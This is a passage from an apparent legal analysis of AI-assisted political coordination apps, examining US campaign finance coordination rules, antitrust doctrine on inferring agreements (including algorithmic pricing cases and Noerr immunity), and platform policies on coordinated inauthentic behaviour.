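The app might reuse the campaign's private talking points in the group's advertisements. It might also learn from the campaign's results which arguments work on which voters, and use that in the group's advertisements. A firewall between two teams of staff would not prevent either. The vendor would have to separate the clients' data and keep the system from using what it learns from one client to help another. The FEC has not said whether such a technical barrier would qualify for the firewall protection. If the two clients use the same general-purpose model and it has no access to either one's private information, similar advertisements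 would not show that information passed between them.

It can also be hard to identify who made a "request". Suppose a campaign's staff connect their monitoring software to an outside group's app. Whenever the software finds a hostile post, it picks a response and the app sends a directive to the group's supporters. Nobody on the campaign chose that post or knew about it. The sensible reading is that the staff made a standing request when they connected the two systems, much as a person who sets up a monthly payment authorises each one. Otherwise, a candidate could avoid the rule by automating communication with the group.

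The answer is less clear if staff give an AI agent a general goal, such as countering attacks on the candidate, and the agent contacts an outside group without being told to. The statute refers to requests by a candidate, the candidate's committees or their "agents", and the FEC's definition of an agent depends on the authority a person has received. An AI system is not a person in that sense, so the FEC would have to decide whether the staff's general instruction authorised the contact, a question that no decision addresses.

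### Who could enforce the rules?

The FEC cannot currently settle any of these questions. The FEC (2026) stated in a court filing that it had lacked a quorum since 1 May 2025. Without a quorum, according to the Congressional Research Service, it cannot issue rules or enforce the law, although the law remains in force and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The FEC therefore could not adopt the rules on input costs or influencers, or penalise anyone during the 2026 midterm campaign.

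The FEC may soon have the four members it needs for a quorum. On 7 December, Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the Senate was expected to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would join two Democrats. More than 300 enforcement matters are waiting, and about a third of them are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

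A restored quorum could make private enforcement harder. If a court orders the FEC to reconsider a complaint and the FEC has too few members to act, the complainant may be able to sue the organiser after 30 days. With a quorum, the FEC can use its discretion to dismiss the complaint, which blocks the private suit under Boasberg's reasoning. Penalties would also require all four commissioners to agree, and a commission with the same two-to-two party balance deadlocked over Correct the Record in 2019.

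## What proves an agreement in antitrust law, and can a shared AI tool supply it?

Election law depends on a connection between a candidate and whoever is paying. Antitrust law is more concerned with connections among people who act alike, so it can help determine whether 5,000 posters who follow one app have agreed to anything. The main American provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

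Courts have read that sentence to require that the defendants made an agreement and that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. Bakeries in a town don't break the law when each raises its prices because flour costs more. But if they agreed on the increase, it is illegal per se, which means they can't defend it by arguing that the new prices were fair. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Anyone who joins an illegal agreement can owe its victims three times their losses, including losses that other members caused.

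### How do courts infer an agreement?

Price-fixers seldom leave a written contract, so courts usually have to infer an agreement. The Supreme Court did so readily in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a powerful Texas cinema chain had sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He wanted them to require cinemas that showed their films later in the run to charge at least 25 cents for evening tickets and to keep the films out of double bills. The distributors largely complied, although nobody produced direct evidence that they had discussed the demands with one another.

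The Court held that this was a conspiracy because each distributor knew the plan involved the others and took part in it. Each would have risked losing business by imposing the conditions alone, so complying made the most sense if it expected the others to do the same.

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the owner of a suburban Baltimore cinema sued film distributors because they had all refused to supply it with new films. The distributors replied that downtown cinemas drew larger audiences. A jury believed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Firms may knowingly make the same choice as their rivals without having agreed to do so, which lawyers call conscious parallelism.

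In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a herbicide manufacturer dropped a discount distributor after other distributors complained about its prices. The Court said that complaints followed by a termination do not prove an agreement. The plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude independent action and shows a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". In a footnote, the Court added that a distributor does not agree to a suggested price just by charging it. The manufacturer must have sought the distributor's agreement, and the distributor must have communicated it.

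That is the standard for getting a case to a jury. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) sets a lower one for starting a lawsuit, which is that the complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. Customers had accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories, but each company had its own reasons to stay out. The Court dismissed the complaint because it described parallel conduct and then asserted a conspiracy without such facts.

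Lawyers call such facts plus factors. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), identified at least three types. The examples below are allegations from that case, in which hotel guests accused Atlantic City casinos of fixing room prices:

- Motive to conspire: the casinos had suffered years of heavy debt and weak cash flow after the 2008 recession.
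- Conduct against self-interest: they kept room prices high while rooms stood empty, although a guest in a cheap room might have spent money in the casino.
- Evidence of a traditional conspiracy: they shared private data through their pricing software, and their managers took part in discussions, led by the software vendor, about avoiding price wars.

The first two types can prove little when only a few firms sell the same thing. As the Third Circuit explained in *Valspar Corp v. E I Du Pont De Nemours & Co*, each firm in such a market has to anticipate how the others will react. Their rational, independent decisions can then look almost exactly like price-fixing.

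### Why a wheel needs a rim

Competitors can conspire without meeting if someone else organises them. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the organiser is the hub and has a separate arrangement with each competitor, or spoke. The competitors must also have an agreement among themselves, which lawyers call the rim.

Toys "R" Us built such a wheel in the 1990s to protect itself from warehouse clubs, which sold toys for less. It persuaded the leading toy makers to restrict what they sold to the clubs. The toy makers did not want to give up those sales while their rivals kept them, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances from one to another. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the toy makers had agreed among themselves.

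Apple played a similar part before it launched the iPad in 2010. Five large publishers disliked Amazon's $9.99 price for new e-books. Apple offered them contracts that let them set higher prices, and kept each one informed of which others were signing. A divided appeals court held in 2015 that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among them.

The plaintiff in *Dickson v. Microsoft* (2002) complained about Microsoft's separate licensing agreements with computer manufacturers, but did not show that the manufacturers had agreed with one another. Such an agreement would have been the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Microsoft as the hub and the licences as the spokes. The appeals court said that "a wheel without a rim is not a single conspiracy", so it had to assess each licence by itself.

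### Competitors that follow the same pricing software

Courts have so far looked most closely at many actors following one algorithm in cases involving hotels and landlords. The vendor is the hub, and the rim is again hard to prove because each customer may have bought the software for its own reasons.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used Cendyn's pricing software. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over about ten years. They gave it private data on prices and bookings, and it recommended room rates. They did not have to accept its recommendations, although staff needed permission in the system to override them. Cendyn said in its marketing that 90 percent of the recommendations were accepted.

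The guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. They argued only that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. The appeals court for the western states rejected that argument in August 2025. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that sells the same findings to several hotels. Those hotels all learn what guests want but still have every reason to compete for them.

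It mattered to the ruling that the guests had not accused Cendyn of using one hotel's confidential data to set another hotel's prices. The judges said their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared such data. They also left open what would happen if a firm handed over its pricing decisions completely. But being free to reject a price would not have protected the hotels if they had agreed among themselves to follow the software. The same court had earlier upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a price list that its members did not have to follow.

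Critics thought the ruling gave shared software too much protection. The American Antitrust Institute objected in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the judges had invented a category of agreements that courts need not test under the rule of reason. The full court declined to rehear the case. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) note in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the Supreme Court declined to hear it on 20 April 2026.

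Three months later, the Third Circuit allowed the Atlantic City case to proceed. It involved the same vendor's software, but the complaint described it differently. The guests alleged that the software combined the casinos' private, real-time data to recommend a price to each casino, and that every casino knew this. The recommendations went straight into the casinos' booking systems. Staff were supposed to override them only in "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each casino on how often it did so. Here too, the alleged acceptance rate was 90 percent.

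The trial judge had dismissed the case, partly because the casinos signed up for the software over a span of 14 years. The Third Circuit replied that the relevant parallel conduct was their continued use of the software, along with rising prices and falling occupancy. The court said the casinos' ability to reject a recommendation did not matter, because people who agree on a price have fixed it even if they sometimes depart from it. It also said the guests did not have to explain how a secret algorithm worked before they had a chance to examine it.

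The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group supporting the defendants, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would now be conspirators. The judges considered a spreadsheet different because it does not gather competitors' secrets and use them to recommend prices. Borrowing an example from a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, they reasoned that if "a guy named Bob" may not collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and then tell the firms what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

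Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich and colleagues see a possible split that the Supreme Court could review, while Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) treats the rulings as largely compatible. The second view is more convincing because, as Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* points out, the Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with one another. The Atlantic City guests have won only the right to look for evidence, which may show that Cendyn's software did not pool data.

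The cases against landlords have lasted longer and have led more to payments than to legal precedent. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued the software company RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases and received recommended rents based on all the landlords' data. Landlords could reject the recommendations, but the renters said that RealPage pressed landlords to accept them and that landlords usually did.

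In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let most of the case proceed. He considered the exchange of private data the most persuasive evidence of an agreement among the landlords, but he applied the rule of reason instead of treating the arrangement as illegal per se. The class action ended in October 2026, when the court approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). No court ruled on whether the landlords had conspired.

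RealPage also settled with the federal government, agreeing to stop using landlords' current private data to recommend rents to competing landlords. Several states want to continue their own claims, as the legal news service Law360 reports in *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia's separate lawsuit is also unresolved. A judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

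Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, faces similar claims in Seattle. It denies that its software uses one client's confidential data to price another's apartments. Although Yardi's clients could choose their own rents, the judge held in 2024 that the renters had described an agreement that would be illegal per se, because landlords can fix prices by agreeing on a starting point. In October 2026 he largely refused Yardi's request to decide the case without a trial and allowed the renters to seek evidence from the landlords, as Law360 reports in *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. Trial courts still differ. Arnold & Porter also cite a March 2026 decision in which a federal judge in Illinois dismissed claims involving the travel technology company Amadeus.

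### Rules that require less than an agreement

Two states have responded by regulating the software itself. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, which adds little to existing law. But it also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person to adopt its recommendation, even if competitors have made no agreement. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's antitrust statute, since plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

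New York's 2025 law covers only residential rents and targets software that collects information from several landlords and recommends rents to them. A landlord who uses such software knowingly or recklessly can break the law without contacting another landlord. RealPage challenged the law, and a federal judge in Manhattan has blocked it for now. According to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, the judge thought RealPage "marginally" likely to prove that the law regulates speech protected by the First Amendment. If it does, the First Amendment surely also protects a recommended political post.

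European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so competitors can break the law by knowingly cooperating without promising each other anything. Courts can infer a company's participation in such a practice from its silence. The EU's Court of Justice applied that rule to an online system in *Eturas* (2016).

Eturas ran a booking platform that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In August 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the platform announcing a 3 percent limit on discounts for online bookings. The platform then applied the limit automatically. An agency could still offer a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

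The Court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it. A national court could infer knowledge from other evidence, but had to give the agency a fair chance to rebut the inference. If an agency knew about the message, the national court could presume that it had taken part. The agency could defend itself by showing that it had objected to the administrator, reported the plan to the authorities or regularly given larger discounts.

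### Have the 5,000 posters agreed to anything?

Each active poster may well have an agreement with the organiser. *Monsanto* requires evidence that the organiser sought the poster's commitment and that the poster communicated it, so publishing the supplied text alone is not enough. The Victory App's requests and rewards are evidence of both the request and the commitment. In variant C, the poster also takes the group's money, so little about the agreement has to be inferred.

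To find a rim joining these spokes, a court would need to connect the posters with one another, and *Interstate Circuit* offers the best argument for doing so. If the app tells each supporter that thousands of others have received the same request, a supporter who then posts has accepted an invitation to act together. The federal antitrust agencies reasoned similarly in the hotel cases. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that competitors can form an agreement by accepting a common invitation through their conduct, such as signing up with the same software provider, even if they have no direct agreement with each other.

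But the film distributors depended on one another in a way that most posters do not. A distributor that imposed the conditions alone could lose business, while someone who defends a candidate alone loses very little and might have done it without being asked. Liking the candidate is enough to explain the post, just as larger downtown audiences explained the distributors' refusals in *Theatre Enterprises*. Posting with the knowledge that others are also posting would then be only conscious parallelism.

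The design of the app could change that answer. If it asked supporters to promise to post if 500 others did too, their promises would resemble the assurances that Toys "R" Us passed between manufacturers. A group chat in which posters divided up the targets would be even stronger evidence of agreement. An organiser could avoid a rim by telling posters nothing about each other. The posters would then be less likely to count as conspirators, but readers would be just as misled.

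The Atlantic City software recommended a separate price to each casino, and average room rates rose by about $15 at one and $60 at another. The judges still regarded this behaviour as parallel because the casinos used the same system and their prices moved in the same direction. By the same reasoning, 5,000 posts could be parallel if each expressed the same talking points in different words. Proving that the posts came from one source is a separate problem, and investigators may need statistical evidence to do it.

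The freedom to edit a post is not a complete defence either. The casinos were also free to change their prices, but the allegation that they seldom did so counted against them. A supporter who publishes nine out of ten drafts unchanged looks committed to the organiser's plan, while one who rewrites a single draft and ignores the rest does not. Most users of a coordination app may be as inactive as the second supporter, since few Act.IL users shared the tweets that app promoted. A court would have to examine posters individually rather than assume that all 5,000 had joined.

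Most plus factors are less useful here because they assume that competitors will try to beat one another. A casino that gives its occupancy figures to a system its rivals also use has done something that needs explaining. Supporters of the same candidate, however, are expected to help each other, and they give up no advantage over other supporters by telling an app how their neighbours lean politically. Their shared motive is equally uninformative, since people who post unprompted also want the candidate to win. Evidence that would show a traditional conspiracy, such as directives, payment records and messages between posters, is more useful.

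*Eturas* would probably not apply to supporters who ignore a prompt. The travel agencies' silence mattered because the platform imposed the discount limit unless they acted. With an ordinary coordination app, nothing is posted if a supporter ignores the prompt. The comparison would be closer if supporters let the app post from their accounts automatically unless they objected. A supporter who knew about a scheduled post and let it go out would be in much the same position as an agency that knew about the limit and left it in place.

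A harder case is the supporter who reads the directive, rejects the draft and writes a similar post that evening. A court that followed *Eturas* might presume that the directive had influenced the post and leave the supporter to rebut it. An American court would require more evidence, which is the better approach for political speech. A travel agency can reasonably be expected to reject an invitation to fix prices, but it would be strange to require a citizen to object to a candidate's message before expressing the same opinion.

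Even a signed agreement among all 5,000 posters would not violate section 1, because it would not restrain trade. The posters don't sell competing products, and their posts don't raise prices or reduce what anyone can buy. Antitrust's methods of inferring an agreement could help a court apply another law, but that law would have to address a different harm, such as deceiving readers about who is behind a message.

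Variant D, in which a company runs the app to oppose a bill, comes closest to commerce, but a single company and its unpaid supporters would still not be competitors. Several rival companies running the app together would have an agreement among competitors. However, their aim would be to influence legislation, and the courts have largely exempted such joint efforts from antitrust law.

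## Does antitrust law apply when the goal is political?

The exemption for joint lobbying comes from a dispute over a campaign much like variant D. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a group of railroads broke the Sherman Act by secretly organising public opposition to the trucking industry.

Trucks had been taking long-distance freight away from the railroads since the 1920s. Twenty-four eastern railroads hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to campaign on weight limits and taxes for heavy trucks and to press for stricter enforcement of traffic laws. Byoir prepared much of the material and the railroads paid for it, but to readers it looked like the spontaneous opinions of independent citizens and civic groups. Public relations firms called this the third-party technique, and every firm the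 railroads interviewed had proposed it. According to the truckers, the campaign persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto the Fair Truck Bill, which would have allowed heavier loads.

Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued, and the trial judge ruled for them. He found the railroads' campaign malicious, because its only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors, and fraudulent, because it deceived officials about who was speaking. He did not expressly find that any particular statement was false, but said the railroads took a "dramatic fragment of truth" and distorted it by emphasis and repetition. He also found that they meant to turn the public and the truckers' customers against the truckers even if no law passed. He awarded the trade association substantial damages and issued an injunction that effectively barred the railroads from any publicity against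 truckers, even under the railroads' own names.

The truckers had used the same technique. They had people from other industries write to and visit legislators, and told those people not to mention being asked. The trial judge excused this as self-defence. The truckers' campaign is closer to variant D than most of what the railroads did, because it relied on real people who contacted legislators themselves.

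### Why the deception did not matter

The Supreme Court reversed the judgment against the railroads. It said the Sherman Act covers agreements to give up commercial freedom or take it from others, such as price-fixing and boycotts, and that an agreement to ask for a law bears little resemblance to those. The Court also reasoned that legislators need to hear what people want, and that people with money at stake often supply much of the information. Prohibiting them from lobbying together might violate the constitutional right to petition the government. The railroads' wish to ruin their competitors therefore did not make their lobbying a violation of the Act.

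The Court agreed that the deceptive third-party technique "falls far short of the ethical standards generally approved in this country". But it said that if the Sherman Act contains a code of ethics at all, that code "condemns trade restraints, not political activity". Hiding the source of the campaign was "legally irrelevant". The Court added that the trial judge could not have thought the technique illegal in itself, since he had not held the truckers liable for using it.

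The ruling interprets one statute and doesn't give organisers a general right to conceal themselves. A legislature could still require the company in variant D to identify itself, within First Amendment limits.

As an antitrust case, variant D is weaker than the one the truckers lost. The railroads were competitors acting together, which the company and its supporters are not. Both campaigns concern a bill, and in both the organiser hides its role from the people it hopes to persuade. The supporters in variant D may sincerely agree with what they post, which makes the campaign look more like ordinary petitioning. AI lets the company produce more voices and make them sound more varied, but the Court's reasoning does not depend on the number of speakers or their wording.

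A language model might also put false claims in the posts, but these probably would not remove the company's protection either. The trial judge made no express finding that the railroads' material contained false claims, but in a later case the Court described misrepresentations as "condoned in the political arena".

The bill might also damage a competitor's reputation with its customers. The truckers had suffered this harm, and the Court treated it as an incidental effect of lobbying. It noted that the trial judge had not specifically found that the railroads directly urged anyone not to deal with truckers.

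### Where the immunity ends

Lawyers call this protection *Noerr* immunity. The Court said the immunity would not cover a campaign that is a "mere sham", in which the appeal to government disguises an attempt to interfere directly with a competitor's business relationships.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the exception in *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972). Some trucking companies alleged that a group of rivals had agreed to oppose their applications for operating rights in state and federal proceedings, and to continue through rehearings and appeals, whatever the merits. The Court allowed the suit to proceed because companies may not use legal procedures to keep their competitors from getting a hearing. It also said that misrepresentation is condoned in politics but not in adjudication.

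A social media post rarely fits the sham exception because it doesn't start a proceeding that a competitor must answer. The company in variant D would be at more risk if its app had supporters file objections to every permit a competitor applied for, and the company wanted the delay more than the refusals. Secrecy alone does not make a campaign a sham. The railroads hid their role, but their campaign was not a sham because they actually wanted the veto.

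*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned people who followed an organiser's directions in person. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Its members were due to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct their votes. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

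The Supreme Court denied the steel companies immunity, even though they had technically followed the association's rules, because they had an economic interest in the result and had helped to make the decision inside a private body that included other market participants. The Court said a publicity campaign aimed at the governments would have been fully immune. An app that sent supporters to pack a similar vote would therefore be exposed to an antitrust claim, but supporters who only post are not taking part in a vote.

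Boycotts are harder to classify because people use them both to protest and to make money. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand racial equality. Organisers wrote down the names of people who broke the boycott and read them out at meetings, and some supporters used violence. A state trial court held participants jointly liable for about $1.25 million of the merchants' losses. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent boycott. It also held that a person is liable for belonging to a group whose other members break the law only if the group itself has unlawful goals and the person specifically intends to further them.

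Eight years later, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court refused to extend that protection to about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C. They represented defendants who could not afford a lawyer, and had refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. They said better pay would improve the defence of the poor, which may well have been true. But they were sellers who had agreed to withhold their services to raise their own pay. *Noerr* did not help them either. It had protected the railroads when they asked for a law that would restrain trade, but the lawyers' boycott was itself a restraint of trade, which they used to get a law raising their fees.

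Even then, the Court said that the First Amendment fully protected the lawyers' lobbying and their efforts to publicise the boycott. If self-employed taxi drivers used a coordination app to announce publicly that none of them would work until the city raised fares, their refusal to work could be illegal, but their posts in favour of higher fares would not be. Customers who used the same app to organise a boycott over a company's racial policies would have a strong defence under *Claiborne Hardware*.

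Antitrust law is most likely to apply to a campaign aimed at a competitor's customers. Suppose three airlines run an app whose posts tell travellers that a fourth airline is unsafe. *Noerr* would not protect them, because they are not asking the government for anything. Even then, the fourth airline would have to prove that the campaign restrained trade, and travellers could still buy its tickets. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), a federal appeals court held that an association of eye doctors had not restrained trade by calling a new operation experimental, because surgeons could still perform it and patients could still choose it.

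The claim would be much stronger if the three airlines also agreed to stop dealing with travel agents who sold the fourth airline's tickets. If only one airline ran the app, there would be no agreement among competitors, and false advertising law would be a more natural basis for a lawsuit.

### Recent attempts to treat speech decisions as collusion

X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large brands in 2024. It alleged that they had organised a boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, the federation's initiative to keep advertisements away from harmful content. X said the boycott cost it billions of dollars. The defendants used the usual defence of parallel conduct. They replied that each advertiser had made "individual decisions" about its own advertising, according to MediaPost's *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To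 Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit*.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026. She found that X had not shown any harm under federal antitrust law (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). She wrote that the only harm X described was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X" (quoted by Simpson Thacher, 2026, a law firm that represented one of the defendants).

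Not all critics of her reasoning support X. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* takes no position on whether the suit should survive, but argues that the judge conflated whether the alleged boycott reduced competition with whether X's losses resulted from that reduction. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, cites *Trial Lawyers* as a case in which an agreement among sellers directly harmed the buyer they dealt with. The criticism seems sound, since a seller loses sales when its customers jointly refuse to buy from it. X would still have to show that the advertisers had an agreement and that competition suffered.

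In July 2026, the federation announced that it had settled with X and would not restart the initiative, which it had closed in August 2024 (WFA, 2026). X is still pursuing ten advertisers on appeal with the Justice Department's support, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The advertisers have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

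Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group associated with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., sued the Washington Post, the BBC, the Associated Press and Reuters in 2023. The group and its fellow plaintiffs allege that the news organisations used a partnership called the Trusted News Initiative to collude with the large platforms and shut out rival reporting on Covid-19 and politics. The defendants suggested that antitrust law has no role in protecting competition between viewpoints, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.'s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets*.

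The Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025) took the opposite position, arguing that the Sherman Act protects every form of competition, including competition in the quality of information. The court does not appear to have ruled on that argument. Even if the court accepts it, the ruling might not apply to variant D, because the plaintiffs are publishers who say their competitors kept them off the platforms, and the posters in variant D don't keep anyone off a platform.

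In 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, reported that corporate advertisements were appearing next to pro-Nazi content on X. In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its investigative powers to demand documents from the group. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the demand covered all communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation, and the data and code behind every study of digital advertising that Media Matters had carried out or paid for. The FTC said it was investigating possible collusion in the advertising industry, while Media Matters said the agency was punishing it for its journalism.

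Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025. She found that Media Matters could probably show that the FTC had retaliated (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). The appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to lift her order. It heard the FTC's appeal in April 2026, but the agency withdrew its demand a week later and the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May (ACLU of D.C., *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). Media Matters (2026) says the FTC also promised never to issue a similar demand to it. No court decided whether a watchdog that pressures advertisers can be part of an antitrust conspiracy.

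Officials still consider using antitrust law against political coordination. The Justice Department is investigating whether the television networks' White House press pool broke antitrust law when it halted coverage of President Donald Trump, according to Law360's *DOJ Investigating White House TV Pool For Halting Coverage*. An agency that investigated a coordination app on similar grounds could demand the organiser's directives and messages to supporters long before any court decided whether the Sherman Act applied. Those records are the most likely to prove coordination, but they would also identify thousands of people and reveal their political opinions.

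Antitrust law has a developed method for inferring an agreement, but the prohibition it is used to enforce does not cover most political campaigns. Under *Noerr*, the company in variant D would not have violated the Sherman Act even if it admitted that it had organised all 5,000 posts and deliberately hidden its role.

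## Do platform rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour cover real users?

The company in variant D can conceal its role behind 5,000 supporters without violating the Sherman Act, but Facebook could still remove their posts. A platform can remove posts that break its own rules without proving a restraint of trade or a contribution to a candidate, and one of Facebook's rules deals specifically with coordination.

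Facebook began using the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018. Kunst and colleagues quote a definition from Nathaniel Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, which covers groups of pages or people that "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". A cyborg campaign could arguably have met that definition. Its posters are honest about who they are, but a reader who takes their posts for spontaneous opinions is mistaken about what they are doing.

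Meta, Facebook's parent company, has rewritten the rule several times since then. The current version almost certainly does not cover a campaign in which everyone posts from their own account.

### How Meta's definition narrowed

An early version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, preserved in its change log, prohibited using accounts, pages, groups or events to mislead people about the popularity of content or its "source or origin", among other things. The accounts did not have to be fake. An organiser whose supporters posted its words as their own would have been misleading people about where the words came from. Only the more serious offence of coordinated inauthentic behaviour required fake accounts, which had to be "central to the operation".

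A later version limited most of the rule to "inauthentic" accounts and pages, and described the serious offence as the work of "adversarial threat actors". In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced another rewrite to "simplify and refine" the policy. The current text no longer mentions deception about popularity, purpose or who controls an account. It prohibits using inauthentic accounts to deceive people about the identity or origin of an audience or of "the entity that they represent". Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is now a "particularly sophisticated" form of this deception, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic.

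None of the four variants involves false identities. Meta also describes a network of accounts "controlled by the same individual or individuals", but each of the 5,000 posters controls their own account and can ignore the organiser. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* standard for advertisers keeps the older wording, which prohibits deception about the origin, popularity or purpose of content, but only when it is done through inauthentic accounts.

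Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, found some covert influence operations among the coordinated activity they studied, but more often they found media groups sharing news stories, activists sharing memes, and advertising networks promoting gambling and scams. They concluded that Meta has been narrowing its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which lets activity stay up that the company would once have treated as a violation. Kunst and colleagues summarise the change as a shift from "people and organisations" in general to adversarial actors. *Towards a New Typology for ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour’* (2024), a set of notes on a talk by Rogers, gives the example of the Daily Wire, a right-wing American publisher whose many Facebook pages promote the same content. This activity may continue because it has no obvious adversarial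 intent.

Kunst and colleagues argue that cyborg propaganda is designed to exploit this gap. That may be true of some newer products, but Act.IL could not have been designed to exploit Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it was recruiting real people in 2017, before Facebook had published one.

### Rules on X, TikTok and YouTube

Other platforms put less weight on whether an account is fake. X's *Authenticity* (2025) expressly allows people to coordinate "authentically" for or against a cause. But it prohibits coordinating with others, or paying them, to inflate an account's metrics, including replies. It separately prohibits repeatedly posting near-identical messages, which X calls copypasta. X's *Developer Agreement* also treats an app that posts identical content across several accounts as spam or manipulation.

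TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) describes a covert influence operation as an attempt to sway public opinion while misleading people about an account's identity, origin, location, popularity or purpose. It also prohibits paying creators to support or oppose a candidate. TikTok has since revised its guidelines, but they still prohibit misleading accounts and the sale of artificial engagement, according to ConductAtlas' *Fake Engagement and Deceptive Behavior Prohibition*.

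YouTube's *Spam Policy* covers coordinated networks of channels as well as individual ones. Users may not offer rewards for likes, views or subscribers, post repetitive or deceptive comments to drive traffic, or use AI to produce large volumes of similar content. Meta's *Spam* policy similarly prohibits exchanging content or engagement for anything of monetary value, with an exception for posts clearly labelled as branded content.

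| Platform | Must accounts be fake? | Does undisclosed payment count? | Does duplicated text count? | Is central direction enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes for inauthentic behaviour, no for spam | Yes | As a sign of spam | No |
| X | No | Yes, if it buys inflated metrics | Yes, if repeated | No |
| TikTok (2023 text) | No, but the account must mislead | Yes, for creators who back or oppose a candidate | Only in networks that steer users elsewhere | No |
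| YouTube | No | Only as a reward for engagement | Yes, if repetitive | No |

An organiser can therefore tell 5,000 people what to post without breaking any of these rules. The organiser risks breaking them by paying people or giving everyone the same text, but AI makes identical text unnecessary.

### When platforms acted against real people

Twitter, as X was then called, suspended 70 accounts in February 2020 for posting identical messages in support of Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign. The campaign was paying hundreds of "deputy digital organizers" in California $2,500 a month to promote him to their friends, partly through their own social media accounts. It supplied text through an app called Outvote, and many organizers posted it unchanged. After the Los Angeles Times noticed the repetition and asked about it, Twitter applied its rule on platform manipulation and spam, which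 prohibited paying people for artificial amplification even if each person had only one account. Some users were suspended permanently, while others could recover their accounts by proving they controlled them.

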